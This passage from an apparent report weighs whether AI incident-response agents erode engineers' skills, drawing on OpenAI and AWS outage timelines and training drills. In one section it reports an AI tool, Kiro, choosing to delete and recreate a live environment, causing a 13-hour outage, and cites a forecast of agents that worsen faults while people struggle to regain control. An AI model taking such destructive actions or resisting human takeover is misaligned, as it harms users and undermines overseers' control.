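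That held only for users who did not appear in the records of two elite contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one of those contests, a larger shift towards AI-like practice was associated with higher team scores, though the evidence was borderline. Yao thinks the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, let through the people who had used it to learn. But programmers also need fewer attempts as they improve, which could explain some of the positive result.

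A lab has no such qualifying round for its on-call engineers. It sees how quickly they resolve incidents with the agent, which may reveal little about how they would manage alone. Wu and colleagues found that people's scores with help led to overestimates of their later scores without it. The newcomer at Anthropic located a crash with Claude's help, but that incident doesn't show how well they can diagnose faults on their own.

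Yao also describes two workplace studies by other researchers. In one, customer-support staff had an AI assistant that occasionally went down. During these outages, people who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. This is the situation that the skill claim is about. The staff had also gained ordinary experience in the meantime, and most customers' questions are presumably more like routine failures than novel incidents, but months of AI help did not leave them worse off when it disappeared.

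None of this research tests on-call engineers without their agent after months of using one. The doctors' responsibility was the closest to an on-call engineer's, but looking for growths is more like noticing a silent error than tracing it. The study of programmers is closest in subject matter, but its participants spent at most 35 minutes with the new library. In their July 2026 review of the evidence on deskilling, Margondai and colleagues describe causal evidence from software engineering as still pending. The skill claim is therefore plausible for newcomers, who still have to learn to find errors, but much less certain for veterans.

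The other workplace study that Yao describes may be a better guide to what would happen to a team. Practising patent lawyers spent three months with AI and then did a task without it. The senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had not had AI. The junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, as if some had used AI to learn and others to avoid learning. This split would not show in a company report that gave only the average. If a lab's junior engineers had split in the same way, how quickly the lab recovered from a novel incident would depend on who was on call.

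## Two outages caused by automation at OpenAI and Amazon

How much it matters who is on call depends partly on what they have to do during the incident. OpenAI and Amazon have published timelines of two large outages in heavily automated systems, which show how the time was spent. In both, ordinary software did something its designers had not foreseen, and people had to fix it. Neither outage was a training-run failure or was caused by an AI agent. Both interrupted services that people were using, so engineers had less freedom to stop and think than they would with a halted training run.

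A recovery can take a long time because engineers know the repair but can't reach the system to make it, because nobody planned what to do in advance, or because the engineers are poor at working it out on the spot. Only the third cause would support the claim that automation erodes engineers' skills, and only if the engineers used to be better.

### OpenAI's engineers lose access

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, which it manages with a widely used program called Kubernetes. The Kubernetes control plane administers each cluster and takes commands from engineers, while the other machines run services such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* explains how a new monitoring service, introduced to make the company's systems more reliable, overloaded the control plane on 11 December 2024.

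The service made every machine in a cluster send requests to the control plane, and each request took more work in a larger cluster. If one cluster has ten times as many machines as another, and each request takes ten times as much work, its control plane must do a hundred times as much work. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster the day before and seen no problem, because the overload appeared only in clusters above a certain size. Engineers had checked how much processor time and memory the service would use, but not how much load it would put on the control plane.

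The working machines could mostly carry on without the control plane, but to find one another they needed DNS, the system that turns a name into a network address, and DNS in these clusters depended on the control plane. Each machine had stored recent addresses, which expired over the next 20 minutes. These hid the failure, an example of the camouflage Bainbridge described, so the rollout continued while most things still seemed to work. Once the addresses expired, all the machines had to look them up again, which added to the overload.

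The rollout ran from 2:51 to 3:20 p.m. Pacific time. Alerts went off at 3:13, and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16, when the first users noticed anything. They knew that removing the new service would fix the problem, but they could only do that through the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond.

To get around this, they simultaneously shrank clusters so that fewer machines sent requests, blocked network access to the control plane to stop new requests, and added servers to the control plane. These steps eventually freed enough capacity to remove the service. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38. Some took longer because many services tried to download what they needed at once, much as the 60 machines at Lablup had overwhelmed their storage.

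Engineers therefore spent three minutes on diagnosis in an outage of more than four hours. Taking ten times as long might have added only about half an hour. The case is also a poor test of diagnostic skill, because the engineers had just made a change and had an obvious reason to suspect it.

The delay occurred mostly because the engineers had lost access. OpenAI acknowledges that it had no mechanism to guarantee access in this situation, and the engineers' decision to try everything at once suggests that they had no tested procedure. A team with more practice might have regained access sooner, but OpenAI's account doesn't show this.

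### How Amazon deleted an address in use

Amazon's outage began late on 19 October 2025 in the largest region of its cloud business, AWS. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for how to spread traffic across the database's servers. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans. They run in separate groups of data centres so that updates continue if one fails.

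Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks that the plan is newer than the one in use. It then works through the database's network names, locking each one so that other Enactors don't interfere. It waits and tries again if another Enactor already has the lock.

For example, one Enactor might start on plan 110 but repeatedly fail to get a lock while a second Enactor puts plan 145 into effect. When the slow Enactor finally gets the lock, it replaces plan 145 with plan 110 because its earlier check is out of date. The second Enactor then deletes plans much older than 145, including plan 110, which is now in use. At 11:48 that night, this sequence left the database's name with no address.

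The next plan should have repaired the damage, but it failed too. Craig Howard, who works on DynamoDB, explains why in a talk (machine-made transcript in Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). Every update also saved a pointer to the plan that had been in use, so that an operator could quickly go back to it. Because there was now no such plan and the code could not handle an empty pointer, this recovery feature made every further update fail and automatic recovery impossible. Hochstein, on his blog Surfing Complexity (2025), counts five mechanisms in this incident that Amazon had added for reliability.

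### A repair nobody had done by hand

An unrelated network fault began in the same minute. Gergely (2025), in *How AWS deals with a major outage*, recounts the response from the perspective of Gavin McCullagh, an Amazon engineer who worked on the recovery. Amazon's automated triage detected that the two problems had started together and flagged the network as the suspected cause. The responders concentrated on the network until 12:26, when they realised something bigger was wrong. By 12:38 they had traced the outage to the DNS records.

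Although they were experienced, they mistook coincidence for cause, as Claude did with Palcuie's lost cache. Their experience may even have made the mistake easier, because a network fault often does explain a database fault. One alarm had directly indicated the real cause, but hundreds were going off, and Howard says it took 15 minutes to sort through them.

The repair took another 107 minutes. Howard's team had practised for updates stopping, but many of its tools needed a working Enactor. Nobody on the team had ever overwritten these records by hand, because the automation had always done it reliably. Gergely calls this the "automation paradox". The records also used long random identifiers, which are harder for tired people to handle than for machines.

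At 1:15 engineers forced the correct addresses into Amazon's internal network, which restored some of the tools they needed. They then found an older plan that had not been deleted, stopped the automation so it would not interfere, and pointed the database's name at that plan. This restored the records at 2:25.

This is the closest either outage comes to Bainbridge's argument, since the automation had worked so well that nobody had practiced the manual repair. But nobody had lost a skill, because nobody had ever done that repair. The team was also unusually well placed, because five of the engineers who had built the Enactors about three years earlier joined the call in the middle of the night. They knew the system from building it, as Meta's engineers knew their diagnostic tools. A team that had only inherited the Enactors would probably have needed longer.

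Corey Quinn, a cloud computing expert, argued at the time that Amazon had lost too many such people. Futurism's *Head in the Cloud* quotes Quinn's view that a company cannot hire "the person who remembers" which unrelated system caused trouble years ago. Quinn inferred from Amazon's public updates that engineers had taken 75 minutes to narrow the problem down, according to the extract in jmason.ie's *Today is when Amazon brain drain finally caught up with AWS* (2025). Amazon's later timeline gives 50 minutes. Gergely rejects Quinn's explanation because so many of the builders were still at Amazon, though this account relies on a current employee. Even if Quinn were right, the problem would be engineers leaving the company, rather than engineers losing skill while automation did their work.

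After the outage, Howard's team built a mathematical model of the original design and found that the design was correct. Small changes over the following years had introduced the fault, so even an engineer who remembered the design perfectly could have wrongly ruled the fault out. The team used Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to compare the model with the code, and it found differences that mattered. They also used Q to search the logs for the start of the outage. It found an event more than half a minute too late, which was an effect of the fault, but the engineers could still use that event to work out where to look.

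### The stage with no procedure

By 2:25 the database was reachable again, but customers still couldn't start new virtual machines. The program that manages Amazon's physical servers holds a lease on each one and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. The checks needed the database, so leases had been expiring since 11:48. When the database came back, the program tried to renew them all, and the renewals took so long that they timed out before finishing.

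If a request expires after five minutes but the queue is 20 minutes long, the request is useless by the time the program reaches it. Meanwhile, a new one has joined the back of the queue, so the program works constantly without achieving anything. A server that has lost its cache creates extra work for itself in a similar way.

AWS writes that there was "no established operational recovery procedure" for this, and that engineers took care not to cause further problems. After trying several remedies, they limited the incoming work at 4:14 and began restarting selected parts of the program, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28.

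| Stage | Finding the cause or remedy | Completing the repair | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clusters | 3 minutes | 80 minutes for the first cluster, 262 for the last | Lost access |
| Amazon's DNS records | 50 minutes | 107 minutes | Misleading network fault, tools that needed the broken component, no practice by hand |
| Amazon's server leases | 109 minutes | 74 minutes | No procedure |

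If lack of skill played a part anywhere, it was most likely in those 109 minutes. Someone who had seen a queue collapse like this before might have limited the work immediately. But AWS does not describe the failed attempts, and caution may explain some of the delay.

Neither company reports that its engineers had become less skilled, but this is only weak evidence that they hadn't. A company apologising to its customers has little reason to say that its staff were out of practice, and an account of one incident doesn't show how well they performed before.

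Amazon's outage shows how a modest loss of skill could lead to long delays. The leases expired gradually, so if engineers had restored the DNS records an hour sooner, there would have been fewer to renew and the program might have kept up. Instead it collapsed, which led to a backlog of network settings. The backlog made health checks fail on working machines, and automation responded by taking healthy capacity out of service until engineers switched it off at 9:36. New virtual machines did not work normally until 1:50 in the afternoon. In the imaginary lab with ten novel incidents a year, one hour of training was lost for each extra hour of diagnosis. At Amazon, an extra hour of diagnosis may have led to many lost hours, but nobody outside the company can work out how many because AWS does not give the number of expired leases at each point.

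### When the repair agent needs the broken system

Amazon's engineers knew that a repair tool must not depend on what it repairs. Other AWS teams keep their locks in DynamoDB, but Howard's team avoided this because the Enactors had to work when the database was down. Their tools for repairing the Enactors still depended on the Enactors. The responders also had to move their conference call to a backup system.

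Using an AI agent to repair outages adds a dependency, because the agent needs a language model and the servers that run it. On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services were failing or unavailable, including the API that other programs use to access its models. An agent that relied on that API would have gone down too, and couldn't have helped repair the outage.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent at Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, answers from one of the models began stalling partway through. Within 14 minutes the agent had written a diagnosis and a recommendation, and the on-call engineer only had to choose what to do. The agent runs on Kiro's command-line tool, and the team that uses the agent also operates the servers that carry the tool's requests. The agent handled this partial fault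 well, but a complete failure of those servers would presumably stop it too, unless it has another route to a model.

The argument that engineers will stop needing diagnostic skill once agents can solve almost everything holds only if engineers can reach the agent. An agent may be unavailable during the outages that affect the most systems, and engineers who have relied on it would have to diagnose the problem without it.

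The danger is smaller for a training cluster because a hung run doesn't normally disable the servers that run the agent. However, the cluster and the agent may share a network, a login system or storage. A lab can keep a backup agent on separate machines, perhaps running another company's model. Howard's warning about emergency routes applies to the backup too, since a lab that never uses it can't be sure that it works.

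A separate agent could still be locked out. At OpenAI, it would have faced the same unresponsive control plane as the engineers, and repeated queries to diagnose the problem would have added to the load.

### An agent with permission to delete

In December 2025 an AI tool called Kiro was involved in an outage at Amazon. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter, engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon instead blames a person's mistake in setting access permissions, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool. It also says the outage affected only a service for tracking costs, in one of its 39 regions.

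Both explanations may be correct, because the permissions let the agent delete the system and the agent chose to do so. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which addresses the permissions but not the agent's judgement.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects an agent to try to repair a difficult fault, make it worse and keep trying, which would be worse than giving up and calling for help. People who arrive late may even have to fight the agent for control.

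Amazon's engineers had a mild version of this problem when they stopped the Enactors before correcting the records. They later switched off the DNS automation in every region and left the records unchanged for several days while they fixed the fault. This was safe because the database didn't urgently need new capacity. A lab that wants to stop an agent this way needs a switch that doesn't depend on the agent, and a record of the agent's changes on a machine that the outage hasn't affected.

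## Ways to keep engineers in practice

Amazon's engineers overwrote the database's DNS records by hand for the first time during an outage. If they had tried it beforehand, they would probably have discovered that their tools needed a working Enactor. Most remedies for lost skill give engineers a chance to practice like this before an outage. Many companies use these remedies, but hardly anyone has measured whether they make engineers better at diagnosis.

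### Bainbridge's remedies

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion is to let operators briefly control the process by hand in each shift. If that seems unrealistic, they must practice on a simulator instead.

In a training cluster, the equivalent of manual control is diagnosing some faults without the agent. Doing this while a run waits leaves thousands of GPUs idle, but ByteDance's software removes machines and restarts the run before anyone knows what was wrong with them. An engineer can then spend an hour on one of those machines and tie up only eight GPUs. Great Circle, a consultancy that sells help with incident management, also recommends releasing software manually at times when little can go wrong.

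Bainbridge thinks a primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that only training for fast, accurate reactions requires a realistic one. Still pictures can teach people to recognise only those faults that show in a steady reading. On that basis, a screenshot would be enough to teach engineers to recognise a dead GPU, but not the memory errors that built up over 55 days at Lablup.

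Simulators can't include faults that nobody knows about, so Bainbridge concludes that training should teach general strategies, for instance by simulating rare faults that the trainer knows about but the trainee doesn't. Written procedures can't cover everything either, so she calls it "ironic to train operators in following instructions" and then rely on their intelligence.

Bainbridge also argues that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods they understand and work at a speed they can follow, even when that is less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the result can't find the step where the disagreement began. ByteRobust's fixed order of repairs is easy to follow, but an agent that searches an hour of logs in seconds is hard to follow as it works, though it can list its steps afterwards.

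### Rehearsed incidents

Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond*, a guide to training the engineers who run its services, describes a weekly game called "Wheel of Misfortune". A game master prepares a scenario, often an old outage that newer engineers weren't around for and others have forgotten. Two people play the on-call engineers in front of the team. They say what they would check or change, and the game master tells them what they would see. Ideally, they have found the cause after 30 to 60 minutes.

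The game needs no hardware, and the players have to decide what to find out next, which is much of the skill of diagnosis. But it starts with an alert, so the players don't practice noticing that something is wrong, which is half the work of handling a silent error.

A British government team used the same approach for people joining its support rota. In *Wheel of Misfortune incident rehearsal for GOV.UK PaaS* (2021), the team's technical lead listed ways the service could fail, how to fix each failure and whom it would affect. The team chose what to rehearse based on the likely effects.

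A class at Google comes closer to teaching general strategies. The instructors tell students that the whole Google News team has vanished on a cruise and that they must run the service. The students trace a request through the servers and draw a map of the system. Halfway through, the instructors ask them to find another point where traffic enters, which shows them that their first assumption was too narrow.

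Google recommends these exercises based on its experience and gives no measurements of their effect. It also says that real outages always teach more than hypothetical ones.

Companies now sell rehearsals too. *Introducing Rootly Academy* (Kalache, 2026) describes simulated incidents offered by Rootly, which makes incident-management software, and the training company Uptime Labs. Each drill lasts 15 to 30 minutes, and AI plays the customers and the other teams. An experienced incident commander then spends five to ten minutes reviewing what went well and what didn't. Kalache says responders practise communicating, coordinating and deciding with incomplete information, but gives no evidence that they handle real incidents better. An engineer could presumably do well in these drills without being able to trace the cause of a hang.

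*EduSOC* (2026) describes a similar simulation for computer security students, in which AI plays the other responders. The simulation was engaging, but the paper leaves its effect on learning and competence to further research.

### Breaking real systems

Meta caused about 1,500 faults on purpose to test a diagnostic tool. Fault injection can also train people. Four times a year, Google's search engineers hold an exercise called "Let's burn a search cluster to the ground!", in which they gradually damage a working system. Beforehand, everyone predicts how it will react and explains why. They then compare their predictions with what happens, which gives them the feedback that engineers miss when an agent makes the repair. The exercise also regularly exposes new bugs that surprise even the organisers.

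Google has also run larger exercises since 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* explains that the organisers deliberately exclude key experts and leaders so that the others have to manage without them. In one exercise, a simulated earthquake disabled a data centre near the company's headquarters. Most teams were locked out of their workstations, and redirecting alerts to other offices required a system that was down. OpenAI and Amazon discovered similar dependencies during real outages.

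In the first of these exercises, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people did, and the organisers learned that the line could hold only 40. People had become better at finding a document, which is a real improvement but not one in diagnosis. The exercises also take up hundreds of employees' time over several days, and they have caused accidental outages and some lost revenue.

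According to Network Computing's *Google Vs. Zombies -- And Worse*, Google's organisers sometimes create silent errors by having someone plant bad data in a system, then measure how quickly people discover it.

### How long practice lasts

Other fields have better measurements of how refreshers help people retain skills. For *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated water treatment plant. A week later, three quarters of them had a refresher of about half an hour, in which they practised the start-up again, took a test, or went over the steps in their heads or on paper. After another week, these students made fewer mistakes than those who had no refresher, and practice helped most. But the students had learned a procedure with known steps, so the experiments don't show that refreshers help people diagnose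 unfamiliar faults.

Studies of resuscitation training cover longer periods. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies* describes a 2018 trial with 87 hospital staff. One group was supposed to practise chest compressions with feedback at least once a month, and 85% of them did. They improved within three months and were still performing well after a year, while staff with conventional training got worse at one part of the technique.

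A lab that gave its engineers only written tests could miss a decline in their practical skills. In *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, students' practical scores fell from 16.3 to 14.8 between one refresher and the next, while their scores on a knowledge test rose.

Nobody knows how often cluster engineers should practice, so monthly practice is a cautious guess. Even in medicine, *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* finds no consensus, since some studies report that skills lasted 14 months and others that they declined within six.

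Which faults engineers practice on may matter as much as how often they practice. Casner and colleagues suspected that airline training covers too few failures, and there is some evidence from flight simulators that varied, unannounced faults prepare pilots better for new ones.

### Agents that hold back the answer

Engineers could also practise during real incidents if the agent didn't give them the answer immediately. Bainbridge warned that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in being "intelligent", and wondered whether people learn less from a display so clear that they don't have to think about it.

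The simplest change is to have the agent ask for the engineer's hypothesis before showing its own. But once the agent has finished, each minute spent waiting for an answer wastes GPU time, and a tired engineer may type anything to get past the question.

An agent could also give hints. *Building Resilience in Immature Organisations Against Cyber Crises Through Immersive Training* (2026) describes a training platform that does this for people who perform poorly, starting with subtle cues and ending by clearly indicating the problem. If a run is slow, an agent could first suggest comparing calculation times, then show the slowest GPUs, and finally name the faulty machine. The evidence that hints protect learning comes from high-school students, so it may not apply to engineers.

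In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a conference talk on AI in incidents, Reed favours letting the agent gather evidence and leaving the conclusion to people. Reed points out that in the experiment with nurses, performance held up better when the AI gave its explanation without its prediction. But people who see only the evidence also miss the large benefit of a correct prediction, and they miss it often if the agent is right most of the time.

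A lab could also reserve some incidents for engineers, with an agent as backup. Some teams at Google put a newcomer in charge of an incident while a veteran diagnoses the fault separately, without changing anything, and helps if necessary. An agent could take the veteran's place and reveal its diagnosis on request or after 20 minutes. A 20-minute delay could waste 2,048 GPU-hours on a run with 6,144 GPUs, so it would make sense to reserve incidents on small jobs.

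Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Teach*, avoid the delay by postponing the lesson. Their prototype at the consultancy Accenture, SHIELD, works alongside the coding agent Claude Code. For every change, Claude Code must record its reasons, the alternatives it considered and its confidence. SHIELD uses the developer's own code and earlier answers to find ideas in these records that the developer may not know. It then adds a question to a queue that the developer can open at any time. If the answer reveals a gap, SHIELD writes a short lesson and later checks whether the developer has understood it.

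In one example, Claude Code changes how long a program waits before retrying a failed request. The program used to wait the same time after every failure, and now waits longer each time, plus a random amount. SHIELD prompts the developer to explain the reason for the change. If a thousand programs fail together and all retry after five seconds, they overload the server again, but growing, random delays spread the retries out. A developer who learned this would be better prepared for failures like the one that overwhelmed Amazon's lease system.

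On-call engineers would much rather answer questions the next morning than at 3 a.m. The records would also preserve the explanations the agent rejected, which an ordinary incident report may leave out. But the agent writes these records itself, and they may not accurately describe how it reached its answer.

Mehra et al. have shown SHIELD to colleagues at Accenture and describe the feedback as promising, but they have not yet tested whether developers learn from it. Developers can ignore the queue, and those who already have more agent output than they can read may well do so.

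### A monthly exercise

A lab could combine several of these ideas in an exercise that also measures skill. Suppose it has eight on-call engineers. Once a month, each gets up to four hours on a small partition of the cluster, with eight machines and 64 GPUs.

Before the exercise, an organiser trains a small model twice, once normally and once with a silent error, such as a GPU that leaves a few values out of its sums. The organiser checks that the error has a visible effect and writes down what counts as the correct cause, which must be more specific than "a bad machine".

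The engineer gets the logs, the loss curve, the checkpoints and the results of the healthy run, and can rerun any part of the training. Nobody tells the engineer whether there is a fault, and occasionally there isn't one. The engineer therefore also practices suspecting that something is wrong, which was the hardest part of Hugging Face's case to automate.

For the first hour, the engineer works without AI and writes down each explanation they consider and the time. The engineer can use the agent for the rest of the session, which shows how well the two work together. At the end, the organiser explains the fault, and the engineer can see how the agent approached it.

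The main result is how long an engineer takes to find the correct cause. If this takes more than an hour, the agent may have helped, so the lab should record only that the engineer did not find the cause alone within an hour. The lab can then track how many engineers succeed within the hour and, if more than half do, the median time for all engineers.

A slower result in July than in January could simply mean that July's fault was harder. To rule this out, the lab can prepare two faults and give each to half of the engineers in January, then swap them in July. Nobody gets the same fault twice, but both months include the same two faults. If the median rises from 35 minutes to 50, the choice of faults can't explain it. (This works only if the engineers don't discuss the January faults for six months, which may be the least realistic part of the plan.)

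With only eight people, if their times typically differ from the average by 20 minutes, the average time would have to change by about 20 minutes between two rounds to stand out from chance. Comparing six rounds with another six would reduce that to about eight minutes.

The exercise also gives engineers practice, so it could prevent the decline it is supposed to detect. To measure both effects, the lab could randomly choose half of the team to train every month and have the others train only in January and July. If only the second group got slower, that would be good evidence that engineers lose skill without regular practice and that monthly training prevents the loss. With only four people in each group, several teams would have to pool their results.

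### Is it worth the trouble?

GPU time is a small part of the cost. Eight four-hour sessions on 64 GPUs use 2,048 GPU-hours a month, a third of what Reflection AI's run would lose if it stopped for an hour. That is about 0.03% of the monthly capacity of a 10,000-GPU cluster. At roughly $2.50 per GPU-hour, the price of idle machines in the OPT-175B logbook, it costs about $5,000. The engineers' 32 hours and the organiser's preparation may well cost more.

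The objection that drills cover only known faults is harder to answer. The organiser can use bugs from other companies or have an agent invent new ones, but someone or something still has to know the cause. Drills will help with a novel incident only if they teach engineers a method that works on other faults. That is plausible, but none of these studies has tested it on cluster engineers.

Engineers with a deadline will also be tempted to skip the exercise, just as most of Casner's pilots never practised with all the automation off. When someone in the audience asked how to motivate engineers to keep their skills, Reed agreed that it was a problem to ask them to care about something "we're also telling them they don't need to care about anymore". A lab could schedule the session as part of an on-call shift, or make it a condition of access to live systems. Google's search team already gives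 trainees more access as they complete their training. (Taking people off the rota for missing a session might not be much of a deterrent.)

The practice could also be wasted if agents soon handle every incident better than people do. It would take each engineer up to 48 hours a year, or about 2.5% of working time, and the lab could stop it at any time. To decide when to stop, the lab could test the agent on the faults used in the exercise and on many more that people have no time for. An agent that solved 50 different faults in a row would probably fail on no more than about 6% of similar ones. The lab might then keep only the exercise that Great Circle proposes, in which the AI tools are down and engineers have to investigate by hand.

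## How much lost skill would cancel the gains

Whether monthly practice is worthwhile depends on how much training time a lab loses when its engineers' skills fade, compared with how much automation saves. Labs do not seem to publish either number, but a simple formula shows how large the loss would have to be to cancel the savings.

Suppose automation resolves R incidents and saves S hours of training on each. Engineers handle the other H incidents but are out of practice, so the lab loses D more hours of training on each than it did before automation. In total, the lab gains R × S hours and loses H × D hours. It breaks even when D = (R/H) × S and is worse off only if D is higher.

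The formula is only an illustration. Meta counted the incidents in the first example below, but every other number in the two examples is an assumption. D covers only training that stops or is wasted, so slower diagnosis doesn't increase D if a lab can resume on spare machines before anyone finds the cause.

### Ordinary automation on Llama 3

Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. People had to handle three incidents, which leaves 416 interruptions for automation if all three were among the unexpected ones. Suppose automation saves 20 minutes each time, for instance because software restarts the run in ten minutes and an engineer who has to get out of bed would take half an hour. It then saves 8,320 minutes, or about 139 hours, which is about 46 hours for each incident that people handled. If a hard incident used to stop training for two hours, it would have to stop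 it for about two days before the lab was worse off.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the 20-minute figure. If automation saved only five minutes per incident, the break-even would still be nearly 12 hours. Since people learn little about diagnosis from swapping broken parts, D was probably small.

Automatic restarts save time only when they work, though. Lablup recorded 12 sequences of automatic retries on its cluster, and only four succeeded. The sequences averaged about six attempts, typically 11 minutes apart, so software could spend an hour on a failure before a person took over. That hour adds to the lab's losses even if the engineer's skills haven't declined.

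### An agent on the hard cases

Now suppose people still handle 30 incidents a year, and an AI agent takes over 24 of them, saving two hours on each. The agent saves 48 hours a year and leaves people six incidents, so the savings disappear if lost skill adds an average of only eight hours to each of those six.

The margin is much smaller with the agent because it resolves only four incidents for every one it leaves to engineers, whereas Meta's automation resolved 139 for every one it left. The agent saves six times as much time per incident, but that doesn't make up for the difference. The practice engineers lose is also more valuable, because the incidents the agent resolves are the ones that needed diagnosis.

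The table shows how the margin changes with the agent's success rate, assuming S stays at two hours and eight engineers share the remaining incidents.

| Share the agent resolves | Incidents left per year | Break-even | Each engineer gets one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 2 hours | 6 months |
| 60% | 12 | 3 hours | 8 months |
| 80% | 6 | 8 hours | 16 months |
| 90% | 3 | 18 hours | 32 months |
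| 95% | 1.5 | 38 hours | 64 months |

A better agent widens the margin, but it also gives skill longer to fade.

Whether eight hours is a lot depends on how long the remaining incidents take. For one that used to take two hours, it means taking five times as long. But agents tend to leave the difficult ones. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines behind a case of silent data corruption, so a team that took twice as long would use up the whole margin. For the bugs that ByteDance's engineers traced in a median of four days without their comparison tool, eight hours is a slowdown of only 8%. (The stress testing took place offline, and training may have continued during some of the other investigations.)

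### Help, wasted time and silent errors

An agent can lower D by helping with incidents that it can't resolve alone. Suppose an incident used to take six hours, and an engineer who is out of practice would need 12 without help. If the agent halves that time by collecting the logs and comparing the machines, the incident takes six hours again and D is zero. The skill claim would be true of this lab but the fragility claim would be false, at least until an incident disabled the agent too and raised D to six hours.

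An agent can also waste time before giving up on an incident. If it spends an hour on each of the six, the net saving falls from 48 hours to 42, and the break-even falls from eight hours per incident to seven.

A single silent error could outweigh all of these gains. If engineers who no longer watch the run closely take six extra days to notice one, and the lab has to discard that training, it loses 144 hours, more than the 139 hours that automation saved in the Llama 3 example. Six days is an assumption, but Hugging Face's engineers took two days to notice their seed bug even though they were paying attention. Automation could also save days instead of minutes if a tool finds a silent error sooner than people would have. Counting interruptions would not measure either effect.

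### The average and the worst incident

Suppose 24 of the 30 incidents used to take two hours each, five took six hours each and one took a day. Together they stopped training for 102 hours. With the agent, the 24 short incidents take almost no time, the five take eight hours each and the longest takes two days, for a total of 88 hours. The average stoppage has fallen from 3.4 hours to 2.9, but the longest has doubled.

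*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* simulates an organisation in which staff and an automated checker both look for errors. The checker is unavailable 20% of the time, and the organisation decides how much staff practice to pay for. With the weakest of three checkers, it keeps all its routine practice and misses about 13% of errors while the checker works and 23% during interruptions, or 15% on average. With the best checker, it keeps none and misses 0.7% while the checker works but 41.3% during interruptions, or 8.8% on average.

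In this simulation, the organisation bears the full cost of every error and foresees the loss of skill, but accepts that loss because the checker usually works. It can protect itself against the worst case by keeping enough skill to catch at least half of the errors without the best checker. This raises its costs by about 15%, but they are still a third lower than with the middle checker.

Staff can also compensate for lost skill by flagging work more readily during an interruption. If they wrongly flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors when the best checker first fails, up from 21.5%. Engineers running a cluster could similarly remove more machines on weaker evidence, which requires spare GPUs but less skill.

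For most training runs, the average is probably a better guide than the worst incident, because a two-day stop wastes about as much compute as two one-day stops. The worst incident matters more if it halts every run at once or makes the lab miss a fixed deadline.

### Published models of skill loss

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* describes a formula for dividing work between people and machines based on their error rates, the good and bad consequences of their decisions, and how often failures occur. The formula takes the person's error rates as given, so it doesn't account for skill loss. More recent models include changes in skill, but they model those changes so differently that they give very different values of D.

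Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, assume that skill eventually settles in proportion to the share of work that people still do without AI, so an analyst who uses AI half the time keeps half of their potential. In the second example people still handle a fifth of the incidents, so they would end up with a fifth of their skill. If they then take five times as long (which Caosun and Aral do not assume), a two-hour incident takes ten hours and D is eight hours, which is the break-even. This is because people who handle a fifth of the incidents at a fifth of the speed spend as long on them as they once spent on all the incidents. The lab would lose if the remaining incidents had always taken longer than average, and gain if skill faded less than this.

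So far there is little sign of such a steep loss. The Polish doctors used AI about half the time, and their detection rate fell by only about a fifth. But that drop was measured after three months, and the model describes skill in the long run.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, assume that people who have lost most of a skill relearn it slowly, so skill can collapse past a tipping point. They estimate forgetting rates from studies in four fields, including 2% a week for doctors and 0.2% a month for pilots. In their model, someone who delegates everything for a year keeps about 35% of a skill at the doctors' rate and 98% at the pilots'. If speed again falls in line with skill, an incident that used to take six hours would take 17 hours at the doctors' rate, so D would be 11 hours, well past the break-even in the second example. At the pilots' rate, the incident would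 take about six hours and nine minutes, so D would be nine minutes, far below the break-even.

Both rates are too unreliable to choose between, because each rests on a single measured decline. For aviation, Park and colleagues also treat the share of pilots who failed simulator tasks as if it were the share of skill lost. Their simulations do support regular practice, since simulated people who had to do 20% of tasks without AI kept 92% more capability than in the baseline.

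*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) separates how good an AI system is from how often it works. In its model, the more reliable the system is, the more involved people must stay in the normal work to keep their skill. With the learning and erosion rates from one of the paper's examples, a worker would need to stay involved in 57% of the work if the AI failed 45% of the time, and in 92% if it failed 5% of the time. But the model assumes that workers who are at least as good as the AI lose no skill, so it describes a new engineer better than a veteran who solves problems the agent can't.

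Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, show that better AI help can reduce total output because people put in less effort and so develop less skill. Output can also fall without any change in skill if people rely on help that sometimes fails. A lab that timed its engineers just after an agent had failed might therefore mistake low effort for lost skill.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured something close to D. They had 56 engineering students diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system. Three quarters worked by hand, then with a diagnostic aid for two hours, then by hand again. These students identified faults faster at the end than at the start, probably because they were still learning. Only those whose aid also carried out the repairs became slightly worse at keeping the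 oxygen level in range.

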